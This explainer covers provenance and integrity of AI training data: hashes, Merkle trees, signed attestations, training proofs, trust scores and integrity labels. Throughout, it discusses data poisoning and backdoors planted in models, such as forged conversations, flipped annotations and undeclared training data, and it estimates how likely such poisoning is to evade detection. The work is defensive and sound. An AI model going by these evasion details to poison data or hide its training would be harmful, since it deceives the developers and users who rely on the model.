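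Suppose an employee copies the product manuals, which are sound, to a server where anyone can read, overwrite or delete files. Under a rule against using data from untrusted places, the firm would have to discard them all. If it recorded their hashes beforehand and kept them elsewhere, it can download the manuals and safely use every one that matches, and knowing who could write to the server adds almost nothing for those files. Without the hashes, the firm could not tell a genuine manual from an altered one, and the location label would be its main warning.

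If the employee had copied the support conversations instead, strangers could have read the customers' details, and matching hashes would not undo that harm. Someone could also delete the only copy of a file from the open server, leaving the firm with only its hash.

### Working credentials in public datasets

A label that names the authorised writers is reliable only if nobody else has their credentials. Truffle Security, a company that sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face for them. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The post is dated 1 June 2026 but refers to events in July, so the company must have published or revised it later.

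The credentials included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 70 with administrative rights over an organisation. Anyone who found a write token could have changed whatever it gave access to, without having to break into the system. Another 223 tokens gave full write access to code repositories on GitHub, where an attacker could have altered the software that processes data without changing the data itself.

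The scan also found 3,343 working keys for Amazon's cloud, of which 907 could list storage buckets. Ayrey used the keys to detect 51.7 terabytes of data in buckets whose settings block public access. The company took this figure from metadata and did not list or open the files, so the keys may not have been able to read or change all of the data.

Truffle Security has a commercial interest in alarming results, and Hugging Face had already integrated its scanner. But Truffle Security counted only credentials that worked when it tried them, so its headline figure does not depend on judging what looks like a password. It says it modified nothing, and its findings show that people could have altered data, but not that anyone did. In a separate incident in July 2026, intruders gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), issued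 on 16 July before its assessment was complete, reports no evidence of tampering with public datasets.

For the appliance firm, the scan means that a list of authorised writers shows which accounts can make changes, but not who is using them. Its settings page may list six employees while one employee's token is in a public file, available to anyone who downloads it. The change log would not reveal the problem either, because it would record the intruder's edits under the employee's name, and in append-only storage that error would be permanent. An audit completed the day before the leak would still be on record with a good result.

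Copying makes leaks hard to clean up. Ayrey traced one working Amazon key, linked to a Brazilian lending company, to someone who had pasted code into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and then in about 18 copies. Deleting the key from one copy leaves it in the others, so its owner has to revoke it, which makes every copy harmless. The appliance firm's web snapshot may contain such keys too. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset* describes an earlier scan in which Truffle Security found nearly 12,000 passwords, keys and other secrets in Common Crawl's data.

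Hashes can limit the damage from a stolen token if the firm stores them somewhere the token can't access. An intruder could still replace the archive, but the firm would notice the next time it checked the archive against them.

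## Proving that a label is authentic

The appliance firm keeps its trust labels in a catalogue and its data in a bucket. Anyone who can edit the catalogue can move the label "read by staff" from one conversation to another, and anyone who can write to the bucket can replace the labelled conversation with a different one. The firm can bind the label to the conversation cryptographically, as the Trusted Data Format can, by writing the conversation's hash into the label and signing the label. A swapped conversation then fails the hash check, and an edited label fails the signature check.

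If each record is signed separately, an attacker can delete records without breaking the remaining signatures. A single hash of the whole archive would reveal deletions, but checking one conversation would require having all the others. A Merkle tree reveals deletions and lets someone check one conversation without having the others.

### A Merkle tree of four records

To build a Merkle tree, the firm hashes each record with its label, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose the archive held only four records. The table uses invented two-character hashes, while real hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

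| Hash | Computed from | Original | After record 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Record 1 and its label | 3f | 3f |
| B | Record 2 and its label | a1 | a1 |
| C | Record 3 and its label | 77 | d0 |
| D | Record 4 and its label | 0c | 0c |
| E | A and B | 92 | 92 |
| F | C and D | 5b | e4 |
| Root | E and F | c8 | 16 |

Someone rewrites the agent's reply in record 3 to grant a refund that the agent had refused. This changes C, and therefore F, which depends on C, and the root, which depends on F. Altering the record's label would have the same effect. The firm can detect the change by comparing the new root with the old one. If it kept the old tree, it can also find the altered record by following the changed hashes down from the root.

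Suppose an auditor has only the original root, c8, and the firm wants to prove that the original record 3 was in the archive. The firm sends the auditor record 3 with its label, plus two hashes, D and E. The auditor computes C from the record, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the result is c8, the record was in the archive. The auditor doesn't see any of the other records. Each doubling of the archive adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a million records takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

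The auditor also needs to be sure that the supposed record is not really a pair of hashes from higher up the tree. The usual precaution, described in code documentation on docs.rs, is to put a marker byte in front of each record before hashing it.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes such a tree for a dataset of about 9,600 traffic recordings, each annotated with a vehicle type. Dahme changed 48 annotations from "truck" to "car" without changing the recordings. Models trained on the altered data mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars on average, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks are rare. Hashes of the recordings alone would not have revealed the change. In Dahme's tree, each record's hash also covers its annotation, and the training program stops if the root differs from the signed one. Like any hash, the root would not reveal an annotation that was already wrong when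 the root was signed.

### Signatures and public logs

One signature on the root covers every record and label in the tree, but the auditor still has to know whose key made that signature. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to accounts instead of keys that people have to store for years. The signer logs in, the service issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes, and the signature goes into a public log called Rekor. An automated build system can sign the same way, with a token that identifies the job it is running.

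A public log makes it hard to change old records without being noticed. *RFC 9162* specifies such logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Rekor uses a similar design. The log is a Merkle tree with one entry per record. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, as D and E did for record 3. A consistency proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator who has deleted or edited an old entry cannot produce a consistency proof. If the broker logged the root of its archive in March, it could not remove the forged conversations in June and then claim that it had never sold them.

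Dahme also recommends signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, because records of a model's origins may have to last a decade or more. Someone who could break today's schemes could sign a false history for an old dataset. Independent copies of the log would help expose the forgery, since they would have no entry from 2026 for a signature forged in 2036.

### Attestations and manifests

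An attestation is a digitally signed statement about how someone made or handled a dataset or model. In the in-toto format, which software developers already use, the statement has a subject and a predicate. The subject identifies a file by its hash, and the predicate contains the signer's claims about that file.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) applies this format to language models. For a trained model, the predicate would list the datasets with their versions or hashes, the sampling method, the training code, the software environment, the main settings and the hardware. The subject would be the model's hash, so nobody could attach the statement to a different model.

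The paper also proposes a gate that every dataset or model must pass before it enters a trusted environment. It checks signatures and attestations, scans the files for malicious code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model until someone converts it to a safer format or supplies the missing provenance.

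Tan and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and have not yet measured how much the gate slows a pipeline or how many threats it stops, though they plan to. They also acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors. Limited testing is common in the field. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as provenance records and release gates, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

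The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a second format, for the content credentials discussed in the NSA's guidance. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, statements about a file, called assertions, go into a claim, which the signer's software signs. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends manifests to datasets and models. Text and binary datasets can't contain their own manifest as a photograph can, so it goes into a separate "sidecar" file with the address of the data. A single-file dataset needs only one hash. For a dataset with many files, the manifest can list each file's address and hash. This list is simpler than a Merkle tree, but checking a single file requires the whole list. C2PA suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation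 parts of a dataset, because an attacker can also do damage by moving records between them.

A model's manifest can name its training dataset as an "ingredient", with an address and a hash. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The ingredients of an intermediate version saved during training are the previous version and the training data. With a complete set of manifests, the firm could trace its support model back through each stage. C2PA (2025) warns that provenance can be incomplete, since people can modify a file without updating its history.

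The list of ingredients is also only a claim by the signer. A supplier that trained a model on the archive and extra data could list only the archive, and every hash in the manifest would still match.

### Proving what data a model learned from

Suppose the firm hires a supplier to train its model, and the supplier states that it used the firm's three datasets and nothing else. Statistical tests can help show that the supplier used the three datasets, for instance by checking whether the model has memorised passages from the archive. They are much less useful for showing that the supplier used no other data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared its own method with an earlier statistical one and found that the earlier method could not reliably detect added data.

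Repeating the whole training run would show whether the label is authentic, but would cost about as much as the original run. The supplier could instead train inside a secure enclave, but the firm would have to trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it.

A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs of a single property of the training. To prove every step, the supplier first commits to the data and the starting weights (the model's adjustable numbers), fixing them so that it cannot change them later. It then proves that each weight update followed correctly from the committed data.

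Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it gave a certain answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training takes a long time, each step depends on the state left by earlier ones, and the process often involves randomness. Liu and Sharma cite one system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, a tiny number for a language model.

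Proving a single property can take less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for proving that a model with committed weights reaches a stated value of its training objective on a given set of texts. But a model that had also learned from forty undeclared conversations could reach the same value. ZkAudit, a system covered in the *Crypto x AI* survey, is broader. The provider commits to the dataset and weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and can later prove that its answers to auditors' questions about them are correct.

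Even a proof of every step depends on what the supplier committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) draws on such proofs to certify a property of models, but it explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges the dataset or chooses it freely.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method is faster because it recomputes only a random sample of the training. Each training update adjusts the weights using one batch of data. A program on the supplier's machines records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. The program includes a hash of the previous entry in each new entry and signs it with a key that it uses only once. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so the supplier cannot insert an extra update between them.

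The supplier could still record one batch and train on another. To catch this, the program recomputes about 1% of the updates from the recorded data and compares the results. It selects the updates using a hash of the entry, which it computes only after the fingerprints are recorded, so the supplier can't know in advance which updates will be checked.

The fingerprints have to be quick to compute, because a model may have billions of weights. The program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes those. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves these numbers intact must affect many weights. They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour while preserving its fingerprint, and the check detected every attempt they report.

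The program hashes every run of tokens of a chosen length in the training data. Someone with a text can then look up whether it was in that data. The lookup finds only exact matches, so the supplier could prove that it had left out a newspaper article and still have trained on a rewritten version.

An honest run always passes. The chance of catching a dishonest one depends on how many updates the supplier falsified. If the program replays each update with a probability of 1%, then *k* falsified updates all go undetected with probability 0.99 to the power *k*. If the supplier secretly added 250 poisoned documents, one per update, they would all go undetected about 8% of the time. Forty forged conversations would go undetected 67% of the time if spread over forty updates, and 99% of the time if placed in a single update. Raising the replay rate to 10% would cut the 67% figure to about 1.5%,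 but would make training slower.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of attacks that use as much poisoned data as earlier research found effective. They spread their test attacks evenly over the training run, which makes detection easier. The 1% replay rate protects much less against an attack concentrated in a few updates, though a model may not learn a backdoor that way.

The largest model they tested had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two processors. Training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured these increases over 100 million tokens, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining mixture held nearly 60,000 times as many.

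The method also relies on the recording program, which runs on machines the supplier controls. In their mathematical proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure link between this program and the rest of the system. For speed, their working version instead hides the program's keys in obfuscated code, and they assume the supplier can't extract the keys or imitate the program. This is a much weaker basis for trust, because the supplier has unlimited access to the code and a motive to break it.

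The person checking the record also needs the model's starting state. If the supplier began with a model from another company, the record covers only the training that the supplier added.

### Signed evidence that is out of date

A signed statement can be genuine but out of date. Suppose the firm tests whether its model quotes the right refund period, signs the result, and reuses it for later releases as long as the model and test questions stay the same. If the signed result has no reference to the script that scores the answers, the old result will still appear valid after someone corrects a mistake in the script.

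In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) studied how often such gaps occur in projects that use DVC (Data Version Control). DVC divides a pipeline into stages and reruns a stage only if one of its declared inputs has changed. In October 2026, the researchers collected 714 public pipelines and examined 38,083 successive saved versions. For each version, they worked out which stages DVC would have skipped and whether the code or settings behind those stages had changed.

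DVC's rule would have avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of versions, it would have reused a result even though some of the underlying code or settings had changed. This would have happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Stages that evaluate models would have been the most affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date. People rely on evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

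Most of the changes were probably harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen cases and found a real undeclared input in 36, but judged that only 14 of the changes could plausibly have altered the result. That suggests the figure is about 1.2% of versions rather than 3.3%. They also tried to rerun 40 cases, but only three produced usable comparisons, and the output differed in one of those. Many public repositories are student or personal projects, so companies' pipelines may be better or worse.

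One affected project was the published pipeline that the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes. In January 2024 a developer changed one line in the script that calculates how uniform and fair the valuations are. The script was not a declared input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. In the replay, 83 of the 264 versions from before August 2024 had out-of-date results. The maintainers declared the scripts as inputs that month, and none of the 141 later versions had out-of-date results.

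Checking signatures alone can miss serious problems. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate and tested it with nine faults and manipulations. When the gate checked only for properly signed, passing results under the current policy, it stopped three of them, including a result that someone had edited after signing. It accepted results for an older dataset and a pass signed by the model's own developers. A stricter version also checked who was allowed to sign each result, which versions of the inputs it covered, and how old it was. This version stopped eight of the nine, but missed an input that nobody had declared because it had nothing to compare that input with.

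When the researchers automatically added the code that each stage imports to that stage's declared inputs, the share of versions that reused outdated results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the pipelines still avoided 81.6% of stage runs.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

A valid signature shows who signed which bytes, but not that the content is true or safe. It identifies the signer only if the signer has kept control of their credentials, as attacks on widely used software showed in 2026.

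On 1 June 2026, Red Hat, a software company, disclosed that attackers had published malicious versions of its packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 packages and more than 90 versions. The malicious versions contained Miasma, a program that stole passwords and keys and used them to spread. The attackers had published through Red Hat's normal release process, so the packages carried what Microsoft calls "authentic provenance signatures". Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attackers had used a hijacked developer account. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the packages passed every check on their origin.

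A related attack in May had reached packages from several organisations, including the AI developer Mistral AI. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for software provenance, reports that the signed statements correctly named the source repository and the build process, because the attackers' code had run inside that process and used its credentials. SLSA argues that stronger isolation between jobs in the build system would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but it concedes that isolation cannot rule out malicious source code or build instructions. In the June attack, according to BoostSecurity, the attackers used the hijacked account to submit their own release instructions, so isolation alone would probably not have stopped them.

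Proponents of signing can reply that signatures still make many attacks harder. An impostor who publishes a package under a similar name cannot produce provenance from the genuine repository. A missing record can also be a warning. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attack in which someone uploaded malicious versions of a Microsoft package directly, bypassing the build process, and advises developers to watch for releases with no matching build. In the May attack, the builds that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have exposed them within minutes.

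Records of origin can also speed up a recall. Microsoft advised customers to search their build logs and provenance records for the affected versions. Red Hat used its build and dependency records to confirm that none of its products contained them, and closed the incident on 17 June. Red Hat's search supports keeping a record of which components went into which product. It is weaker evidence for signatures, because Red Hat does not mention in its bulletin that it used them in the search.

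The appliance firm would benefit similarly if it discovered the forty forged conversations. The broker's signature covers them, so the firm could rule out its own employees and its cloud provider and ask the broker who had added them. If the broker had published its root in a log, other customers could check whether they had bought the same archive and use the forged records' hashes to find the conversations in unaltered copies. Unlike a software package, though, the data may already have been used to train a model. Each customer would then have to retrain the model or find another way to remove the backdoor.

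## Combining trust labels and passing them to derived data

The appliance firm may have several labels for the same conversation: a signature from the broker, a log of who has held it, and a note about the server that stores it. Its training script has to turn these into one decision about whether to use the conversation. The firm also filters, merges and rewrites its data, so it needs a rule for labelling the results.

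### Scores that build up along the way

In a data confidence fabric, each machine that handles a piece of data attaches a note about what it did, and software computes a score from the notes. *Project Alvarium* (Todd, 2020), written by an engineer at Dell Technologies, describes how this works for "edge" data, such as readings from sensors outside a company's network. A sensor signs a reading and sends it to a gateway. The gateway checks the signature, adds details such as its software version, and passes everything on to a server and then a cloud application. Todd defines the score as a measure of confidence in how the data was delivered.

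Dell finished a prototype in August 2019, according to LF Edge's *Alvarium*, a page from the Linux Foundation's group for edge computing. It ran on a single system and processed simulated sensor readings. As Dell Technologies' *Building the First Data Confidence Fabric* explains, each reading started with a score of zero, and five steps raised it:

1. A security chip in the gateway signed the reading, and the software checked the signature.
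2. The software refused every request for data that did not come from the fabric itself.
3. Another program attached provenance metadata.
4. The fabric stored the reading in IPFS, a storage system that finds files by their hashes.
5. The fabric registered a pointer to the reading, together with the score, on a blockchain.

Dell added up the points, aiming for a "Perfect 10", and presented the sum as a demonstration. Todd's paper gives an example with six checks. The extra one is a basic test of the content, such as whether a value is within an allowed range. Each check earns 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction in between. For example, a gateway that could attach only four of five pieces of provenance metadata would earn 0.8. Todd also gives a version that multiplies the results, so one failed check makes the whole score zero.

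A summed score doesn't show which check failed. A conversation without a blockchain entry and one without a signature would both score five out of six, although the missing signature is more serious. LF Edge expects later scoring methods to use weights and to let some failures reduce confidence to zero.

Dell gave its code to the Linux Foundation, where it became the starting point for Project Alvarium. Speakers from Dell and University College Cork described a more flexible design in *Building a community-owned data confidence fabric with distributed ledgers and smart contracts*, a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM. The machines along the data's route only record facts, such as whether a device has a security chip. Whoever verifies the data chooses the weight of each check and computes the score once, at the end, so two customers can score the same data differently. The speakers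 gave every check one point and called these "dummy weights".

In the demonstration, a program on a blockchain charged the customer for annotations and paid Dell, the provider. A provider paid this way earns more by adding annotations, even uninformative ones. If the customer simply adds up the points, each extra annotation recording a success also raises the score.

Writing all these annotations to a blockchain adds a lot of overhead. *Efficient Data Confidence Fabrics with compact annotations* (Khalid, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) shortens the annotations and reduces the number of transactions. It reports gains in transaction efficiency of up to 93% in the cases considered. If that means 93% fewer transactions, one transaction replaces about fourteen at best. The figure compares two versions of a fabric, so it does not show how much overhead a fabric adds compared with having none.

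One of the main techniques is to put many annotations into a single transaction, which makes each one harder to find. *Techniques for improving the efficiency and security of Data Confidence Fabrics* (Khalid, 2025) proposes two aids for finding them: lookup tables and Bloom filters, which are compact summaries that show whether an annotation is definitely absent or probably present.

Khalid, Óg Murphy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Obfuscating Network Structure from Blockchain Analysis* that outsiders could also use the annotations to work out a network's structure and communication paths. Khalid's thesis adds that timestamps can reveal the structure too, and proposes encrypting machine names and randomly shifting the times. If the appliance firm published a log of these annotations, its competitors might learn which call centres it uses.

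### Average, product and minimum

Suppose the firm scores a copy of its archive from 0 to 1 for origin, custody and storage. Origin gets 0.9 because the broker signed the archive, and custody gets 0.9 because the log of who held it is nearly complete. Storage gets 0.1 because an employee left this copy on a server where anyone can change files. Another dataset gets 0.5 for all three.

| Rule | Archive (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Other dataset (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
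|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average ranks the archive above the other dataset, while the product and the minimum rank it below.

Averaging makes sense if strength on one count makes up for weakness on another. A good origin does not make up for an open server, because once a stranger has replaced the files, it no longer matters who wrote the originals. Giving storage more weight helps only if the increase is large. If storage has weight *w* and the other two counts share the rest, the archive scores 0.9 − 0.8*w*, so storage would need more than half the total weight to bring the score below 0.5.

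*Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (2026) uses a weighted score of this kind for neural networks that run on physical hardware whose behaviour can drift. The score rises with the confidence and freshness of an output and falls with noise and drift. The paper shows that the score stays between 0 and 1 if the weights add up to 1, and small devices can compute it quickly, but both properties hold even if those weights are badly chosen.

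Multiplying the three scores is correct if each is the probability that one stage went well and the stages are independent. The archive would then have an 8.1% chance of having come through all three unharmed. Independence is doubtful here because one stolen password might let an intruder edit both the custody log and the files. Multiplying also gives longer records lower scores. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.35, while two give 0.81, so a broker could raise its score by leaving eight careful steps out of the log.

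Taking the minimum requires the fewest assumptions. The firm only has to put its scores in order, so it could use "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. If the scores are probabilities, the minimum is also an upper limit on the chance that all three things went well, because that chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. For the archive, the chance that all three went well is between 0 and 0.1, depending on how the failures are related, and the average of 0.63 is far outside this range. But the minimum ignores every score except the worst, so an archive with 0.1 on all three counts would get the same combined score as this one.

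None of these formulas allows for one check making another unnecessary. A matching hash would show that the files are intact despite the open server, yet all three would still count the 0.1. The firm would do better with a written condition: accept the archive if the broker's signature is valid and either the hash matches or only authorised staff could have changed the files.

### Why a handling score is not the chance that data is true

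Dell's prototype processed simulated readings, which did not measure any real temperature or pressure. The readings could still receive points for signing, storage and every other step.

A score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of being true only if about 90% of the records with that score were true, and somebody would have to check a sample against the facts to find out. Good handling can preserve the data's original accuracy but can't improve it. If the model that wrote the firm's dialogues got the refund period right in 70% of them, it would still be right in only 70% after perfect signing and storage.

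*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) proposes an organisation to vouch for data that companies trade. It argues that certification can cover who the provider is and whether anyone has tampered with the data, but cannot guarantee that the content agrees with real-world facts. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, found that none of the edge systems it reviewed assessed the authenticity, accuracy or completeness of the data itself. Systems for crowdsourced data mostly rated the people who supplied the data rather than the data.

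*Enhancing Trust in Inter-Organisational Data Sharing* (2025) proposes levels of assurance for how confident a user can be that a dataset's information is true. It describes who would issue and rely on them but leaves defining the levels to later work. Unlike a sum of passed checks, one of the Eclipse Foundation's scores for software is explicitly defined as a probability. Experts estimate how likely it is that the evidence linked to a statement forms a complete argument for it.

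### Labels on derived data

Computer-security researchers worked on passing labels to new data long before language models existed. Kenneth Biba set out the best-known approach in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba's model gives every file and running program an integrity level. Under its strict policy, a program may not read files below its own level or write to files above it, so if the firm ran its cleaning program at a high level, the program could never open a web page.

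Biba's low-water-mark policy is more flexible. The program may open the page, but it then drops to the page's level and can no longer write to anything higher. Whatever it writes afterwards is therefore no more trusted than the least trusted thing it has read:

level(output) ≤ min(level(program), level(input 1), …, level(input *n*))

The minimum rule for checks also applies to inputs. A program's output gets the lowest trust label among everything the program read, even data it didn't use, because an attacker who controlled any one input might have influenced the output.

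The FreeBSD operating system has a module that works this way. According to Debian's manual page *MAC_LOMAC(4)*, the system lowers a program's grade when it reads an object with a lower grade. The system may also withdraw the program's access to shared memory that it already has open. Researchers at Stony Brook University note that programs can fail unexpectedly when they lose privileges like this. For example, the firm's cleaning program might open a protected output file, read one web page, and then be unable to write its results. The researchers designed a variant of the policy to avoid such failures.

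Suppose the firm uses three levels: 1 for data from unknown authors, 2 for data that a known supplier has signed, and 3 for data that staff have checked. The web snapshot is at level 1 and the purchased archive is at level 2. The firm knows which model wrote the dialogues, but that model probably trained on web pages by unknown authors, so the dialogues are also at level 1. The firm's own model trains on all three datasets, so it and its outputs are at level 1. Even the product manuals drop to level 1 if they pass through a quality filter trained on web pages.

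The usual objection is that nearly everything ends up at the lowest level. Secrecy labels have the reverse problem when a document takes on the highest secrecy level in use at the time. If someone looks up a word in a dictionary while writing a top-secret briefing, the dictionary becomes top secret. The objection is especially serious for language models because so many of them learn from the web. If almost every model and every text a model has handled is at level 1, the label no longer helps to choose between them.

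Part of the problem is that the low-water-mark rule treats a program as if it could have done anything with its inputs. The firm usually knows more about what the program does, and can apply the rule separately to each kind of processing.

| Processing step | Label on each record | Label on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, with matching hashes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Filtering or removing duplicates | Stays the same for the records that remain | Can be no higher than the filter's level, because the filter chose the records |
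| Merging | Stays the same | Takes the lowest level among the datasets |
| Adding annotations | Stays the same for the text, while the annotation takes the annotator's level | Takes the lower of the two |
| Rewriting with a model | Takes the lower of the source's level and the model's | Takes the lowest level among the records |
| Generating with a model | Takes the lowest level among the model, its instructions and any source texts | Takes the lowest level among the records |

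Under these rules, each manual stays at level 2 after filtering if its text still matches the original. The filtered collection drops to level 1, which is reasonable because a bad filter could have removed every manual that mentions a safety recall.

Alvarium's software records some of the necessary information. Dell's *EdgeX Alvarium Integration Part1*, a set of slides, describes one function for data that a program has changed and another for data that it has only passed on. But Dell's prototype added to the score after each successful step, while under Biba's low-water-mark rule a processing step can only lower the level or leave it unchanged. A conversation that a well-secured machine had rewritten could therefore gain points in the fabric and drop a level in Biba's model.

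### Raising a label by review

Defenders of the low-water-mark rule can reply that a low level need not be permanent, because someone can check the output and raise its level. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model for business data includes such a check. A certified procedure takes unverified input, such as an order a clerk has typed in, and either converts it into valid data or rejects it. The person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it.

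The firm's staff could raise the dialogues' trust level in a similar way. They would compare every refund period with the firm's actual terms, correct the wrong ones, and label the dialogues "refund terms checked". That label would justify level 3 only for the refund terms, not for the safety advice in the same dialogues, which nobody had checked.

Reviewing the forty forged conversations could do harm, because an employee who checked them for spelling and politeness might well raise them from level 2 to level 3. Reading a conversation can't establish who wrote it, so to confirm its origin the firm would need other evidence, such as the call centre's phone records or its own list of order numbers. Anyone who raises a label therefore has to record in it what they checked and against what. The firm should also keep the old label so that it can reverse the change if the reviewer proves careless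 or dishonest.

Review is also slow. At two minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take one person about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A language model could read them much faster, but if it was trained on the open web, it is at level 1, so under the low-water-mark rule its verdicts are too. The firm would first have to vouch for the model as a reviewer, for instance by testing it on conversations that staff had already checked.

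### Agreement between independent sources

A source can also earn trust by publishing accurate information. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google developed this idea in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used software to extract 2.8 billion facts from the web, then used those facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

The method starts with a guess about how accurate each source is. It uses the sources to estimate which facts are true, giving accurate sources more influence. It then updates each source's accuracy according to how many of its facts now seem true, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method also estimates how often the extraction software misread a page, so that the software's errors do not lower the source's estimated accuracy.

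Agreement is strong evidence when sources are independent. Suppose a dishwasher takes either a 10-amp or a 13-amp fuse, with both equally likely beforehand, and three websites that are each right 80% of the time all list 13 amps. If they reached their answers independently, the probability that 13 amps is correct is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is 80%, the same as for one website.

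Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two good sites often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently. Dong had used this clue in earlier work with Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava. It is less reliable for model-written text, because two sites that use the same model may repeat its mistakes without copying each other. An attacker who owns many sites can also make copying harder to detect by varying the wording and giving each site some accurate content.

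Oppold and Herschel, in *Trust in data engineering* (2022), criticise scores based on the similarity of information from different sources. They accept that such scores can help find correct values, but point out that nobody has validated them as measures of trust in the ordinary sense, which involves accepting a risk. The appliance firm could use agreement more narrowly, to help it choose between conflicting fuse ratings, as long as it compares the sources before curation. A pipeline like Olmo 3's, which keeps one page from each cluster of near-copies, removes much of the evidence of which sources agreed and which copied.

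Checking whether sources agree cannot reveal that the forty conversations are forged, because a genuine private conversation also normally appears in only one place.

### Testing the effect of each group of records

The effect that data has on a trained model is also evidence of whether the data can be trusted. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses provenance to find poisoned data before deployment. The method groups untrusted records by origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied them. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without it, then compares their accuracy on a small set of trusted records. If the model without the group is more accurate, the method discards the group.

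Earlier methods tested each record separately. Testing a whole group makes the effect of poison easier to see and needs far fewer training runs. Provenance also allows a version of the method for when the firm has no trusted records. This version splits every group between training and test data, then removes the suspected group from both.

The researchers used a simple simulation to illustrate why a compromised source has to be removed from both the training data and the test data. The source had pushed a model's boundary between two classes to 2.84, when the true boundary was at 0. Removing it from the training data moved the boundary to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the source's false records were still in the test data. Removing it from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93%.

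Their main experiments used the version with trusted records. They trained simple classifiers on data from imaginary devices, some of which supplied only poisoned records. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Testing single records | Testing groups by origin | All poison removed |
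|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1 | 50.6 | 75.4 | 90.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 70 | 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 92.6 |

Grouping usually helped a lot, but with 50 records per device and one device in ten compromised, it did worse than no defence. Discarding a group by mistake removes a lot of good data, and Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing the group size with this in mind. The method also needs enough trusted records. In another experiment with the same attack, it began to do better than no defence at about 120 trusted records and came close to perfect detection at 280.

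The researchers assumed that attackers control only some of the sources and cannot forge the provenance records. They left attacks by several colluding sources for future work and considered only attackers who want to make the model less accurate overall. Ordinary test questions would not trigger the backdoor from the forty forged conversations, so the filter would probably keep those conversations. The broker's upload log would give the firm a better lead.

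Cost is another obstacle. The firm could afford to repeat a short training run for each of a few dozen accounts at the broker, but not to pretrain a model for each of the 40.8 million hosts in its web snapshot.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe VAMP, a system that puts hashes of the datasets, training software and finished model into signed manifests. They chose cryptography partly because statistical detection produces both false alarms and misses. VAMP protects the records of origin that the grouping method depends on, but its hash checks do not measure how any group affects a model.

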